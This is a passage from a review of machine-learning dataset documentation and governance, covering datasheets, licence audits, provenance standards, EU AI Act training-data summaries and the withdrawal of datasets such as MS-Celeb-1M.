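Dataset authors also tend to supply what a repository's form asks for. All 25 datasets on Hugging Face had information on how to contribute to them, but only one of the other 75 did. Rondina and colleagues conclude that the companies and universities that run repositories could do much to improve documentation.

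Rondina and colleagues checked whether information was present, not whether it was correct. They deliberately left out academic papers, which may contain some of the missing information. Choosing datasets by popularity also favoured older ones, and none of the 50 on OpenML and UC Irvine had been updated since the start of 2021. The counts therefore show that the gap Hutchinson and colleagues described was real, but not whether the remedy they proposed works.

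Larger counts from 2026 cover more ordinary datasets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 1,158 of 3,338 datasets (35%) had no README, the introductory text file usually included with a project. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, of which 13% had a task label and 10% had a language label. Many of these may be test uploads not meant for others, and a dataset without a language label may still have a good description. But neither count is evidence that careful documentation has become normal.

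### Who has the time

Lack of tools is not the explanation. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Repair*, reviewed 59 publications on dataset documentation and counted 51 tools, 31 of them from 2022 to 2024. They identified four habits among the designers that probably discourage adoption:

- Designers disagree about how documentation is supposed to help. Some want creators to reflect, some want users to be able to inspect the data, and others want to repair badly kept collections. Few offer evidence that their tool achieves any of this.
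- They build general-purpose tools with little input from users. In 30 of the 51 cases they mentioned no involvement of users or other affected people, and in only two did they both consult such people and build in what they had heard.
- They seldom discuss the labour. Finding out what an outside firm paid its annotators, or judging whom a dataset might offend, takes time and access that one engineer may not have. Automation often just moves the work, since someone still has to check the output.
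- They leave it to others, at some later date, to fit the tool into an organisation's existing systems.

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues treat the proposal by Hutchinson and colleagues more favourably than most in this review, contrasting its deliberate approach with the quick fixes that other designers offer for existing data. But they also list it among the proposals that neglect the rules and structures governing data inside organisations, and that leave adoption for the future. Naming an owner for each stage divides the work but doesn't give anyone more time to do it.

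A review of this kind can show what designers wrote and whom they consulted, but not why an engineer ignored the result, because Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues did not interview engineers. Their sources were also all in English and mostly Western.

Computer vision engineers interviewed by Miceli and colleagues most often blamed poor documentation on lack of time. An employee in Buenos Aires said that on a small job a client might buy eighty hours of work, and spending twenty of them on documentation would not pay. An intern who was auditing the Sofia company said that clients had never demanded more transparent records.

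Law can create that demand. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, a FAccT 2026 paper, Wang, Irion and colleagues interviewed fourteen people in the European Union between April and December 2025. Ten did technical work and four worked in compliance at audit firms. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to show that they handle personal data properly, and the EU's AI Act adds requirements on data quality and documentation for high-risk systems. Most interviewees said that audits, legal duties and fear of fines drove their work on data quality, and one analyst thought a large fine could bankrupt the company.

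Even so, they usually wrote datasheets and similar records after the fact, and the records soon went out of date. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report, and joked that retracing a dataset from source to model would mean having to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools". Software recorded what had changed between versions but not why. The implementation diary should record those reasons. Responsibility was also unclear. One analyst's team had assumed that the legal department was reviewing its procedures, while the legal department assumed that the team had them under control.

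These complaints closely fit the diagnosis of Hutchinson and colleagues, and the interviewees asked for some of the same remedies, including named roles, templates and regular reviews. They also said that managers rarely rewarded the work, which is consistent with the vicious circle. But nobody in the study had tried the five documents. Wang and colleagues found their interviewees largely through professional contacts, most of them at large companies, and could not check the interviewees' accounts against internal systems. The study is good evidence of how the problem looks from inside regulated firms, but weak evidence of how widespread it is.

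### Making it compulsory

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference whose datasets Bhardwaj and colleagues scored, can impose a penalty that researchers care about. It already required a Croissant file, which lets search engines find a dataset and software load it. In May 2026 the chairs of its datasets track announced that the file must also contain information on responsible use (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*).

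The new fields come from an extension to the format, described in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024). Jain, Akhtar and colleagues designed it because datasheets and most other forms are written in ordinary prose, which software cannot easily search or compare. They planned it around five needs: recording the data's life cycle, describing how people or machines labelled the data, documenting community contributions, assessing safety and fairness, and checking compliance with the law.

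NeurIPS (2026) requires a smaller set of fields. Authors must report the dataset's limitations, known or suspected biases, sensitive personal information, likely social effects and source datasets, and whether any of the data is synthetic. They must describe how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, including the instructions to annotators. They must also give evidence that the data measures what it is supposed to measure, and list uses to avoid, which Rondina and colleagues found for only two datasets in a hundred. Reviewers check that the information is there, and the conference may reject a paper that lacks it.

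The process therefore includes all three phases of accountability on a small scale, because authors inform, reviewers discuss and the conference can refuse publication. Compared with the five documents, though, the required fields include no maintenance plan and nothing on pay. Authors submit the file with the finished dataset, so it can't shape the dataset's requirements unless they read the rules before they started. The forum consists of other researchers, so the melanoma patients would have no part in it. Reviewers check whether each field is filled in, so an author can meet the requirement on bias by writing "no known biases".

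*CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that more than 700,000 datasets have Croissant files, but hosting platforms generate most of the basic fields automatically and leave the responsible-use fields for people to complete. The platforms also require the data to be uploaded first, which rules out much medical data. *Croissant Baker* introduces a program that runs on the data owner's own computers, so no upload is needed. A hospital could use it to describe its files and columns, but would still have to write the rest itself.

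CroissantMiner proposes using software to do some of that writing too, by extracting the responsible-use fields from published papers. This could save authors a lot of copying, but it can't recover a reason nobody wrote down, such as why the team dropped a month of blue-tinted photographs.

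## Whether knowing where data came from protects the people behind it

Datasheets, diaries and Croissant files mostly serve the people who build and use datasets. The people whose words and faces are in the data are concerned instead with whether anyone asks them first, tells them afterwards, and lets them withdraw. A company can publish a full list of its sources without having asked anybody, and someone who finds their photograph in one of those sources may have no way to get it removed.

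The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, wants standard records of sources, licences and consent so that developers and creators can act responsibly. Emily Maemura, who studies web archives at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thinks these records are too narrow and too concerned with ownership.

### Checking the licences

The Initiative began with an audit of licences, which Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. The audit covered 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets of the kind developers use to adapt a language model after its initial training. Annotators gathered the licences listed on three sharing sites, then looked for one that each dataset's makers had given to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. If they found several, they applied the strictest terms.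 They found no licence for 31% of the datasets, and terms that limited another 432 (23%) to non-commercial or academic use.

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Listed licence in a different category from the auditors' | 170 of 519 (33%) | 309 of 569 (54%) | 81 of 559 (14%) |
| Terms too permissive, including some blanks | 29% | 27% | 16% |
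| Restricted datasets listed as open to commercial use | 58 of 432 (13%) | 122 of 432 (28%) | 7 of 432 (2%) |

Longpre and colleagues emphasise the third row, but it counts a blank as too permissive whenever the makers had restricted use. A blank may make a cautious developer avoid the data, while a false "commercial use allowed" could lead a developer to violate the restriction. The last row covers only those false listings, which are most common on Hugging Face. The auditors suspect that contributors to the sites often mistake a licence for code for a licence for data. The number of restricted datasets is also debatable. The auditors counted data generated with OpenAI's models as non-commercial because OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build competing models, but those terms may not bind someone who only downloads the data.

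Correct licences would help developers respect the wishes of whoever compiled a dataset, but the compiler is often not the person who wrote the text. About 6% of the audited datasets drew on Reddit, and their licences show what the compilers allow, not whether any Reddit user agreed. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that compilers may not hold copyright in material they took from elsewhere, and that most developers seem to assume they own their datasets outright.

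### Tools that work separately

The group's next paper dealt with consent more directly. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, argue that tools exist for each part of the problem but do not work together:

- Authenticity tools attach a tamper-evident record of origin to a single picture or recording. They do not cover copyright or privacy, and they do not suit compilations of millions of files.
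- Opt-out tools include robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Crawlers can ignore it, and an owner can't use it to allow research but forbid commercial training. A separate registry lets creators record their own wishes, but compiling one is laborious.
- Documentation standards, such as datasheets, hold much more detail, but creators have little incentive to fill them in and users have no easy way to check them.
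- Libraries of datasets trade size against quality. Common Crawl, a huge free copy of the web, is accurate but gives little detail. Hugging Face is broad but often wrong. The Initiative's own collection is accurate and detailed, but it is small because experts have to do the work.

Longpre and colleagues want one framework to connect these. It would cover every medium, let users verify entries, and keep the links to original sources when someone repackages the data. A painter's refusal could then stay attached to a picture as it moves from a website into a dataset and then into any larger collection. They also want regulators to set minimum standards and consider legal protection for companies that disclose their data sources, since disclosure now makes a lawsuit more likely.

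The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote a provenance standard that is now going through the standards body OASIS Open, according to Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*. But a shared format does not make crawlers comply when people refuse to have their data collected. Opt-out systems also treat silence as agreement, whereas contributors to a community archive agree before anything is added.

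### What archivists mean by provenance

Maemura replied both to the Initiative and to Jo and Gebru. She thinks any lessons from archives should start with provenance, the principle modern archives are based on. It requires archivists to keep each creator's records together, in their original order and separate from everyone else's, because a letter is easiest to understand beside the letters that surrounded it. A scraped dataset mixes the writing of millions of people and discards most of that context.

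Archivists have since widened the idea to include the society in which a record was made. One of Maemura's examples is a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck wrote on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. A dataset's documentation might name Steinbruck and his employer. The archivist Tom Nesmith's account of the journal's origins also included the Aboriginal communities who wrote on birchbark, Steinbruck's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family who kept the journal, and the editors and translators who turned it into a book in 1999.

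Maemura draws three lessons from this history. The first is that evidence is always partial, and politics influences which parts survive. Under apartheid, for example, South African officials destroyed some records and archivists selected among the rest. She adds that gaps do not always need correcting, since people may have chosen to stay out. This complicates Jo and Gebru's plan to collect speech from immigrant neighbourhoods that scraped text leaves out, because an undocumented immigrant may have good reason to leave no recording. Jo and Gebru's interviewers would at least have to ask, so that person could refuse. Refusing is harder when a developer fills the gap by scraping more data.

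Her second lesson is that many of the people behind data hold no rights in it. She cites Michelle Caswell and Marika Cifor, who argue that archivists have duties to a record's creator, the people it describes, its users and the wider community. Longpre and colleagues mention that a community might not want to be part of facial recognition, but in their list of what a record should contain, the entry for consent covers only the data's creators. A person photographed by someone else fits only under "private information".

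Caswell and Cifor's approach is also limited, because an archivist who considers what the people in a record would have wanted is still deciding for them. When those people are dead, the archivist often has no alternative, but many people in machine-learning datasets are alive, and a developer could ask them.

The third lesson is that a documentation standard can't replace the work of interpreting data. Maemura wants trained "data archivists" who would study how a dataset came about, talk to the communities in it and keep revising the description. She doesn't estimate the cost, and the Initiative already finds expert labour a constraint even though its experts mostly trace licences and sources. Her case rests on a close reading of one group's papers and includes no trial of data archivists. It is strongest as a criticism of what the records omit. An archivist would still need to know which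 website a picture came from before interpreting it.

Frances Corry of the University of Pittsburgh argued in 2026 that archives could learn from machine learning in turn. According to Pejathaya's summary in *New Open-Access Article* (2026), archival ideas had already influenced datasheets, and the transparency practices developed for training data could now help archives explain how a collection came about as well as what is in it. Jo and Gebru had admired archives for recording their decisions, but Corry argues that readers may never learn what those decisions were.

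### Telling people, by law

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect.

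Developers must use a template that the European Commission published on 24 July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as a "common minimal baseline". The six-page form has three parts. In the first, developers identify themselves and the model, and give the types and amount of data. In the second, they describe their sources: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, data from their own users, synthetic data and anything else. In the third, they explain how they dealt with limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

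The Act calls for summaries that are broad in scope rather than technically detailed. A novelist might therefore learn that a developer used a certain collection of books, but not whether her novel was in it. Article 53(1)(d) does not require developers to ask her permission.

In the FAccT paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised a way to grade the summaries. They broke the template down into 242 questions, with separate questions, for example, on whether the developer gives a name and whether it gives contact details. Each answer earns 1, 0.5 or 0, multiplied by a weight for importance. The weights run from 1 to 25, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* (2026). Transparency means that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness means that people can find,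 open and understand it. One researcher scored each document and a second checked the scores.

In January 2026 they found only four summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
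| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Bielik lost points because its developers sent readers to outside papers for the list of public sources. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, so it had little to disclose and an easier task than most.

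A summary can score highly and still be false, because the graders have no access to the training data and so assume the information is correct unless they see a discrepancy. Blankvoort and colleagues also did not test the summaries with artists, publishers or anyone else with rights to enforce, so "usefulness" is the researchers' own judgement.

Many more summaries have appeared since. By 2 December 2026, *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80. The lab had graded 64 and was still assessing the other 16. The tracker also listed 46 models that the lab believed needed a summary but for which it could not find one.

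All the large developers missing in January now appear in the tracker, but with poor grades. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have no grade above C+ on either measure. Only ten summaries earned at least a B+ on both, all from smaller or more open developers such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss AI Initiative. For usefulness, 44 of the 64 summaries got a C or lower, which the lab defines as "not transparent and useful". This pattern fits Longpre and colleagues' argument that disclosure exposes developers to lawsuits, since those with little to fear from disclosing have disclosed most, but the grades alone can't establish developers' motives.

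The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating compliance and that developers risk fines. The law has clearly led more developers to publish something, but how much detail is enough will have to be settled through enforcement.

### Getting out again

Someone who learns that their face is in a dataset may want it removed. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined what happened when makers withdrew whole datasets. They analysed 946 papers that cited three datasets of images of people, or material derived from those datasets. Two of the three, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had gone offline in 2019. Microsoft had scraped MS-Celeb-1M from the web without consent, and some of the people it included as celebrities were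 private individuals. DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people across several cameras, had violated Duke University's research ethics rules.

Peng and colleagues sampled one-fifth of papers and found, among those published in 2020, 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. That suggests several hundred uses in the year after the datasets were withdrawn. The true number is probably higher, because the team could not find every derivative and did not count use outside published research.

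MS-Celeb-1M remained available after Microsoft withdrew it. Less than two months later, somebody uploaded a copy to a file-sharing site, and other researchers had cropped, cleaned or relabelled the pictures and released the results under new names. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, but of 21 online repositories offering models trained on the dataset, just three repeated that condition. The makers also didn't clearly ask people to stop using it. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed the data because the research challenge was over.

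*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a search on 10 December 2022 found only four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M. The search was a Google query for the dataset's name together with "GitHub", so it could easily have missed projects that used a renamed derivative. Luccioni and Crawford found that more than a third of the ImageNet models they counted relied on the withdrawn 2011 version, which suggests that old copies last for years.

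Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, proposed a standard procedure at FAccT. Corry is the same researcher who later wrote about archives. The team compared six datasets that their makers had withdrawn or partly removed, and found that only the makers of one, Tiny Images, had asked users to delete their copies. Their framework has three parts: a public report on the withdrawal, a permanent identifier for the dataset, and a central repository where anyone can look up its status. In the report, the makers would give:

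1. the reasons for withdrawal and the risks
2. a plan for stopping access, warning users and dealing with derivatives
3. a way to appeal
4. a timetable
5. rules for who may still study the data
6. a commitment to publication checks, under which conferences could reject papers that use withdrawn data.

In an invented example, a laboratory withdraws a dataset of six million scraped pictures of faces. It emails everyone who applied to download them and asks another site to take down its copy. These notices would help researchers who don't know that a dataset has been withdrawn, and publication checks would give them a reason to care. They would do less about companies that publish nothing. The makers also still decide whether to withdraw a dataset. The appeal is for people who object to a withdrawal, but a person in one of the pictures needs a way to demand one. A maintenance plan could provide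 that if the makers know who is in the data and keep control of the copies.

Some critics of datasets oppose withdrawal altogether. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-400M, a huge open collection of images and captions, found serious problems but argued against retraction, because closing a dataset makes it harder to study while large private ones stay hidden. This argument is weaker when circulating the data is harmful in itself. LAION, the organisation that made the dataset, took a larger successor, LAION-5B, offline after reports that it contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Luccioni and colleagues' fifth item offers a compromise for less extreme cases. It would end general access but let approved researchers examine a locked copy.

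None of this removes anything from a model that is already trained. Longpre and colleagues note that methods for making a model "unlearn" data often leave some of the information behind or damage the model. Lo's *Memory Without Origin*, an essay on requests to train models on archival collections, argues that an archive permanently loses control of such use unless it has secured protection by contract beforehand. People in scraped photographs have no chance to negotiate such a contract.

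Regulators can make companies delete models as well as data. Luccioni and colleagues describe a US Federal Trade Commission settlement with Ever, a photo app company that had trained facial recognition on its customers' pictures without properly telling them. Ever had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. To enforce such an order, a regulator needs to know which pictures went into which models.
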